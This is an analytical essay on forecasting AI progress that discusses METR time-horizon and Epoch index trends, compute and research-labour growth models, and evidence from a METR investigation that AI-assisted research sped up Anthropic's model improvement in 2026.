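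Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* gives rough odds that each loop could sustain acceleration by itself once AI does the research: about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. Chip technology having higher odds than software fits the estimated returns, which are about 5 for chips and close to 1 for software. But the estimate for chips comes from decades in which people did the research, and the odds are judgements based on unpublished mathematical work by two of Davidson's co-authors, Halperin and Thomas Houlden.

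## AI trend lines in 2025 and 2026 and how forecasters treat their inputs

Forecasts of AI progress rely heavily on two trend lines. METR's *time horizon* is the length of task an AI system can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. It has grown exponentially since 2019. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, has risen by a fairly steady number of points a year. Forecasters extend both lines to estimate when AI systems will do weeks or months of work on their own. Like Moore's law, both lines plot progress against time and leave out the computing power and people behind it.

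### How steady the lines have been

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a METR paper, illustrates the simplest kind of forecast. OpenAI's model o1 had a time horizon of 39 minutes, and horizons had been doubling every 218 days. At that rate, models would reach tasks that take a person a month after about eight more doublings, or 4.8 years from o1's release.

That rule soon underpredicted METR's estimates. For a model released fourteen months after o1, it predicts a horizon of about two and a half hours. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released at that point. METR had changed its task set in the meantime, which may explain part of the gap. *METR Time Horizons* puts growth since 2024 at about tenfold a year, compared with 3.3-fold under METR's earlier estimate.

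The newest points are also the least certain. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. The top is 13 times the bottom, a difference of about a year of progress even at the faster rate. Lee therefore thinks the apparent acceleration could be a statistical artefact. But even the bottom of the range is twice what the old rule predicts, so noise in this one estimate is unlikely to explain the whole gap between the estimate and the prediction.

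Epoch's index showed less sign of a break in early 2026. Citing a graph by the writer Ramez Naam, Marcus wrote in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that Anthropic's next major model, Claude Mythos, was "not actually far off trend" on the index. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* suggested that Mythos might mark an acceleration, but noted that it was a single data point and that an unusually large increase in training compute could explain the jump. In that case, the jump would not be evidence about AI's contribution to research, and companies could repeat it only by paying for another increase of the same size.

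### Growth in compute, chips and staff

The inputs behind these AI trend lines have grown much faster than the research effort behind chips. The table combines estimates collected by Cunningham and colleagues with figures cited in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025).

| Input | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Computing power used to train leading models | 4- to 5-fold |
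| Total supply of AI chips | 3.3-fold |
| Staff at leading AI companies, 2023–2025 | 2- to 3-fold |
| Staff at OpenAI alone | 1.6-fold |
| Computing power for AI agents that do research | No published data |

The chip industry took more than 17 years to increase its research effort 3.3-fold. The staff figures measure research effort less precisely than the others because they count all employees, including salespeople. Computing power is also a research input. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went into experiments and other runs that did not directly produce a released model.

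Such fast growth also makes progress respond sooner when inputs change. For chips, a small gap between the actual growth rate and its balanced value takes about ten years to halve, which is also how long research effort takes to double. For AI, the gap would halve in about seven months if λ were 1 and research effort grew as fast as the supply of AI chips. A change in research inputs that would hardly affect Moore's law for a decade could therefore change an AI trend within a year or two.

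### If compute grows more slowly

Whitfill and colleagues asked what would happen to the time horizon if companies could not keep expanding their computing power at the old rate. Their model has two equations:

Y = F(A·C),

growth rate of A = θ · E^λ · A^(−β).

Y is the time horizon, C is training compute, E is the compute used for experiments, and A is algorithmic efficiency. A·C is therefore *effective compute*, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. The second equation is the idea production function with experimental compute as the only research input. The argument has three steps.

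1. Suppose that 1% more effective compute lengthens the horizon by η%. The horizon then grows at the rate η times the combined growth of A and C.
2. In the long run, algorithmic efficiency grows at r times the growth rate of experimental compute, where r = λ/β.
3. If both kinds of compute grow at the same rate g, the horizon grows at the rate η·(1 + r)·g.

If η and r stay the same, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon. Whitfill and colleagues estimate η at about 0.45 and cite an r of about 0.95 for OpenAI. With these values, if compute grows 3.3-fold a year, the horizon doubles about every eight months, close to METR's original trend. If compute grows 1.8-fold a year, half as fast on a logarithmic scale, the horizon takes nearly 16 months to double.

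They applied this to OpenAI's forecast of its compute spending up to 2030, as the news site The Information reported it, and assumed that growth then continues at the 2029–2030 rate. On this path, compute growth stays close to its old trend until about 2028 and then slows. AI systems that complete month-long tasks half the time arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of their doublings fall in the slow period.

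To check whether η is constant, they compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models in one family share nearly the same algorithms, so their differences come mainly from compute. A single slope accounted for 91% of the variation in the logarithm of time horizon within families and benchmarks, and for 95% after a correction for inefficient training. But the line flattened slightly at the top. If that flattening is real, additional compute has less and less effect, and the delay for week-long tasks grows from two years to seven.

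Whitfill and colleagues do not call the evidence decisive, because two families are a small sample and many of the horizons came from benchmarks other than METR's tasks. Their forecast also relies on a trend like Moore's law, since they converted OpenAI's spending into computing power by assuming that the amount a dollar buys will keep rising as it did from 2018 to 2025.

Whitfill and colleagues' model leaves out human researchers, which matters little if only people do the research. When they added human researchers, halving the growth of compute reduced the growth of the horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. Leaving out AI researchers matters much more. The model treats compute, not labour, as the limit on progress, which rules out acceleration through software alone. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge this and offer their forecast only for as long as that assumption holds.

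### AI's contribution to AI research in 2026

In its 2025 paper, METR expected limits on compute to slow the growth of the time horizon somewhat, and the automation of AI research to speed it up once horizons reached tens of hours. Some models seem to have reached that range in 2026, and AI's role in research grew steeply that year.

According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic said its Claude models "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that the AI completed most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. AI either led or did large portions under close human direction in more than 90% of the work, but none was fully autonomous. Anthropic based the ratings on internal records such as Slack messages.

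The 26% does not measure the feedback share s, because Claude could lead a quarter of the tasks and still add little to total research effort if people would have finished those tasks quickly anyway. The share of tasks Claude leads could also rise because cheap AI work makes it worth running many minor experiments that people would have skipped before.

Direct measurements of how much AI helps researchers have produced conflicting results. METR (2026) repeated an experiment in which software developers had taken 19% longer with AI tools in early 2025. Returning developers seemed to take 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. Newly recruited developers took 4% less. The true benefit may be much larger, because the developers and tasks that gained most from AI tended to drop out of the experiment.

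Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, started from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If that code is as good and as concise as before, every model he tried implies that coding agents have more than doubled each researcher's output. Others at METR disagree. The result depends mostly on the assumption about code quality, since AI systems can easily produce more lines of code for the same result.

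AI agents working alone did much less well. In METR's NanoGPT experiment, six AI models could each spend up to $10,000 trying to speed up a training program that volunteers had already sped up from 45 minutes to under two. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that the best two models made training about 1% and 1.5% faster. The easy gains were already gone, but the result still suggests that in mid-2026 AI helped research mostly by assisting the people who used it.

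### METR's investigation at Anthropic

On 5 November 2026, METR published the strongest evidence so far that AI had changed the slope of the trend. Its researchers had spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) on the company's own version of the Epoch index, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR estimated the overall acceleration on well-specified tasks at about twofold but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3.

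Estimates of the speedup had been rising. The blogger thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement) that Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 in September put it at 1.5-fold or more. The documentation for a later model, Haiku 5.5, put it at 1.7-fold. METR's figure is higher because it includes models that Anthropic has not released. Thezvi concedes that one could still argue from public models alone that the rate had not changed apart from a jump at Mythos. A company uses its newest models in research before it sells them, so the public trend line can stay straight for months after progress inside the company has sped up.

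METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, though it calls that number very uncertain. METR also thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

Several weaknesses could make the figure too high. The index covers tasks whose results are easy to check, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. Naam points out in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that Anthropic was also catching up with its rivals. He cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the company's acceleration. That need not contradict METR,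 which ruled out only training compute. Experiments and AI agents also cost money, and one analysis counts spending on agents as an outside input while the other counts it as AI's contribution.

Outsiders cannot settle the matter because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of the conclusions and defended the cuts. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing exactly what drives the speedup would show other developers how to go faster. METR's estimate is still better evidence than staff surveys because METR had access to internal data. In those surveys, Anthropic employees said the newest model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR gave their answers very little weight.

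### Steady lines and changing inputs

An unchanged slope is compatible with quite different changes in the research behind it. The version of Whitfill and colleagues' model that includes researchers can show how. It gives labour 67% of the weight in algorithmic research and experimental compute the rest. With r at 0.95, effective compute grows at the rate

1.31 × (growth rate of compute) + 0.64 × (growth rate of research labour).

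Research labour here means the number of researchers multiplied by the factor by which AI raises their output. The first row of the table uses the growth of AI chips and of OpenAI's staff, and each other row changes one or two assumptions. These are illustrations, with parameters fitted to data from one company from before AI did much of the research.

| Case | Compute, growth per year | Research labour, growth per year | r | Pace compared with first row |
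|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help from AI | 3.3-fold | 1.6-fold | 0.95 | 1.0 |
| AI doubles researchers' output every year | 3.3-fold | 3.2-fold | 0.95 | 1.24 |
| The same, but ideas get harder to find | 3.3-fold | 3.2-fold | 0.57 | 1.0 |
| Compute slows and AI makes up for it | 1.8-fold | 5.5-fold | 0.95 | 1.0 |
| Enough AI help to match METR's estimate | 3.3-fold | 22-fold | 0.95 | 1.9 |

In the second row, AI doubles each researcher's output and doubles it again the following year, but the trend becomes only 24% steeper. Feedback of this strength would be hard to detect with error bands as wide as METR's. In the third row, greater difficulty cancels the gain entirely, much as Kurzweil suggested might happen with chips.

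The fourth row is the most misleading for a forecaster. The line stays straight because two large changes offset each other, so anyone who extended it would unknowingly rely on AI's contribution. If that contribution stopped growing, the slope would fall well below its old value, even though the technology had shown no sign of slowing.

Delay is a weaker explanation for a steady trend in AI than in chips, because research effort in AI leads to progress within months. But training a model, preparing it for release and learning to use it in research still take time, so a few steady quarters are weak evidence that feedback is absent.

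A lasting doubling of the pace would be hard to achieve, as the last row shows, because a single jump in productivity speeds up progress only temporarily. Adopting coding agents may have made Anthropic's researchers several times as productive within a year, which could produce a burst of progress close to METR's figure. With these parameters, the faster pace would last only if AI multiplied their output again each year. Otherwise, the returns to research would have to be higher than 0.95.

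Cunningham and colleagues describe another way a burst could end. Suppose that training a model involves two processes, each using half of the computing power, and that AI can improve only one of them. If AI makes that process ten times as efficient, training still needs 55% of the original computing power. Even unlimited improvement could not reduce this below 50%. METR saw no significant bottleneck of this sort that would stop progress over the next 12 months, though its view changed several times during the investigation and it has little confidence in its current one.

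### Extending the line with error bands

Extending a fitted line with error bands, as Farmer and Lafond did for Moore's law, works only if the slope stays the same. For that to happen, the growth of inputs and the returns to them must either persist or change in ways that cancel out.

Among public AI models, this method has done better on Epoch's index than on METR's time horizon, and worst when people applied the line to work outside the benchmark. Naam compared time horizons predicted from capability scores with data on what AI agents accomplished inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the agents managed tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after he adjusted the company's figure upwards for flawed tasks and tools, and about nine minutes at Google. The predicted horizons were 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. METR measures tasks by how long a generally skilled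 programmer takes, and a specialist may be up to ten times faster. Allowing for a tenfold difference would still leave a three- or fourfold gap. A constant slope on a benchmark therefore does not guarantee a correct forecast of practical work.

### Forecasting from stated inputs

A forecaster can instead make the inputs explicit, as Whitfill and colleagues do, and extrapolate only the ratio between progress and compute growth. The slope may then change, but η, r, the division of compute between training and experiments, and the role of research labour have to stay the same. This lets anyone who disagrees with OpenAI's spending plans insert a different spending path and get a different date.

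The method has little track record, since the slowdown it was built to handle should not begin until about 2028 on OpenAI's projection. METR's finding is an early sign that it may fail, because progress at Anthropic sped up without faster growth in training compute. Faster growth in experimental compute could still explain the speedup in a way that fits the model, but if AI labour was the cause, the ratio has already changed.

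Structural models go further and include an equation for AI's own research. In Tom Davidson's 2023 compute-centric model, which Cunningham and colleagues describe as an early formal model of AI takeoff, AI takes over more tasks as effective compute grows. In 2025 the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems speed up AI research more and more. In such models, the slope and its ratio to compute can change, but the models still require the deeper relationships to stay constant, including λ, β, how easily AI can replace people, and the link between a model's general ability and its usefulness in research.

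*AI 2027* has a mixed record. By Naam's comparison, it overestimated the length of real research tasks that AI can do in late 2026 by more than a hundredfold. The *AI 2027* team had warned of a gap between benchmarks and real work, and has since updated its forecasts. Yet thezvi notes that the twofold speedup METR reported came several months ahead of the scenario's timeline. A model can get the speedup roughly right while being wrong about the abilities that were supposed to produce it, in which case getting the speedup right gives little reason to trust the model's next prediction.

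Cunningham and colleagues estimated in September that feedback was below the level needed for self-sustaining acceleration, and two months later METR found that the pace had doubled. In their model, if AI adds to human effort without reducing its weight, feedback multiplies the old slope by 1/(1 − r·s). A pace of 1.9 times the old one corresponds to an r·s of 0.47, and METR's lowest and highest values, 1.3 and 3, correspond to 0.23 and 0.67. All of these, and the 0.56 implied by the 9% estimate, are below the threshold of 1, so the two results are consistent. But this inference assumes that AI caused the whole acceleration and that growth has settled at its new rate. If progress was still speeding up in October, the true r·s could be higher.

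### Adapting after a break

The econometricians Michael Clements and David Hendry found in the 1990s that simple adaptive methods can forecast better than causal models after a break. Many causal models produce forecasts that return to a long-run average. If that average shifts, the model keeps predicting a return to the old one and repeats the same error each year, even if its other relationships are right. A method that projects the most recent change makes one large error and then adjusts. The forecasters whom Lucas criticised did something similar when they corrected the constants in their equations.

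Suppose a capability index rises by 12 points a year for five years and then by 24 points in the sixth. Three forecasters predict the rise in the seventh year. One uses the average rise over all six years, another repeats the sixth year's rise, and the third uses a causal model in which AI makes progress 20% faster than the old rate.

| Method | Forecast rise | Error if the new pace lasts | Error if the old pace returns |
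|---|---|---|---|
| Six-year average | 14 | 10 too low | 2 too high |
| Latest change | 24 | None | 12 too high |
| Causal model with too little feedback | 14.4 | 9.6 too low | 2.4 too high |

The forecaster with no theory wins easily if the sixth year marked a lasting change, but does worst if the change came from one unusually large training run, as Todd thought possible for Mythos. The adaptive method needs only the latest change to persist for a short time, but it gives forecasters no way to know whether that will happen. They also cannot use it to predict a break in advance or the effects of a limit on compute that nobody has yet tried. Noisy data make its forecasts less reliable, since a forecaster who projected the difference between two of METR's recent time horizons would be projecting mostly measurement error.

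A reasonable compromise for short-term forecasts is to give recent observations more weight without discarding older ones. In the example, a forecaster who weighted the latest year and the old average equally would predict 18 points and be wrong by six in either case.

### Parameters nobody has measured

Critics can reply that structural models only move the guesswork. These models replace the one number a trend line requires, which anyone can check against the data, with several, and the modeller can choose values that produce whatever date seems plausible.

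The gaps in the data strengthen this reply. Besides the missing figures on AI agents, Cunningham and colleagues point to an inconclusive attempt to measure how easily labour can replace experimental compute. Researchers also lack a suitable price index for AI research, because wages rise while the price of computing falls, so even known budgets would not be enough to calculate how fast research effort grew.

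Where estimates exist, they can be far apart. Whitfill and colleagues put algorithmic progress at about 3.5-fold a year, but their 95% interval runs from 1.9-fold to 37-fold. The value of η, which determines how much a given amount of compute or algorithmic progress lengthens the time horizon, is also uncertain. Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points on the Epoch index correspond to one doubling of the time horizon at 80% success. Cunningham and colleagues use 6.5 points for each 2.7-fold increase in compute. Together these imply an η of about 0.9, twice the estimate of 0.45 from Llama and Qwen, though the comparison is rough because it mixes different models and success rates.

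However, a forecaster who extends a straight line also makes assumptions about these parameters. For AI since 2025, the line stays straight only if AI adds little to the growth of research effort or if something else offsets what it adds. The single number is easy to check against the past, but testing whether it still applies requires the same data that structural models lack. Until companies publish those data, a structural model is more useful for identifying which inputs a forecast depends on than for producing a date.

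Cunningham and colleagues say three measurements would narrow the range most: the growth of algorithmic efficiency inside the companies, the share of research spending that goes to each input, and the share of technical advances that AI systems produce. METR's investigation suggests that Anthropic already has much of this information. McCandlish has said the company will publish its own analysis of how fast its AI research is progressing.
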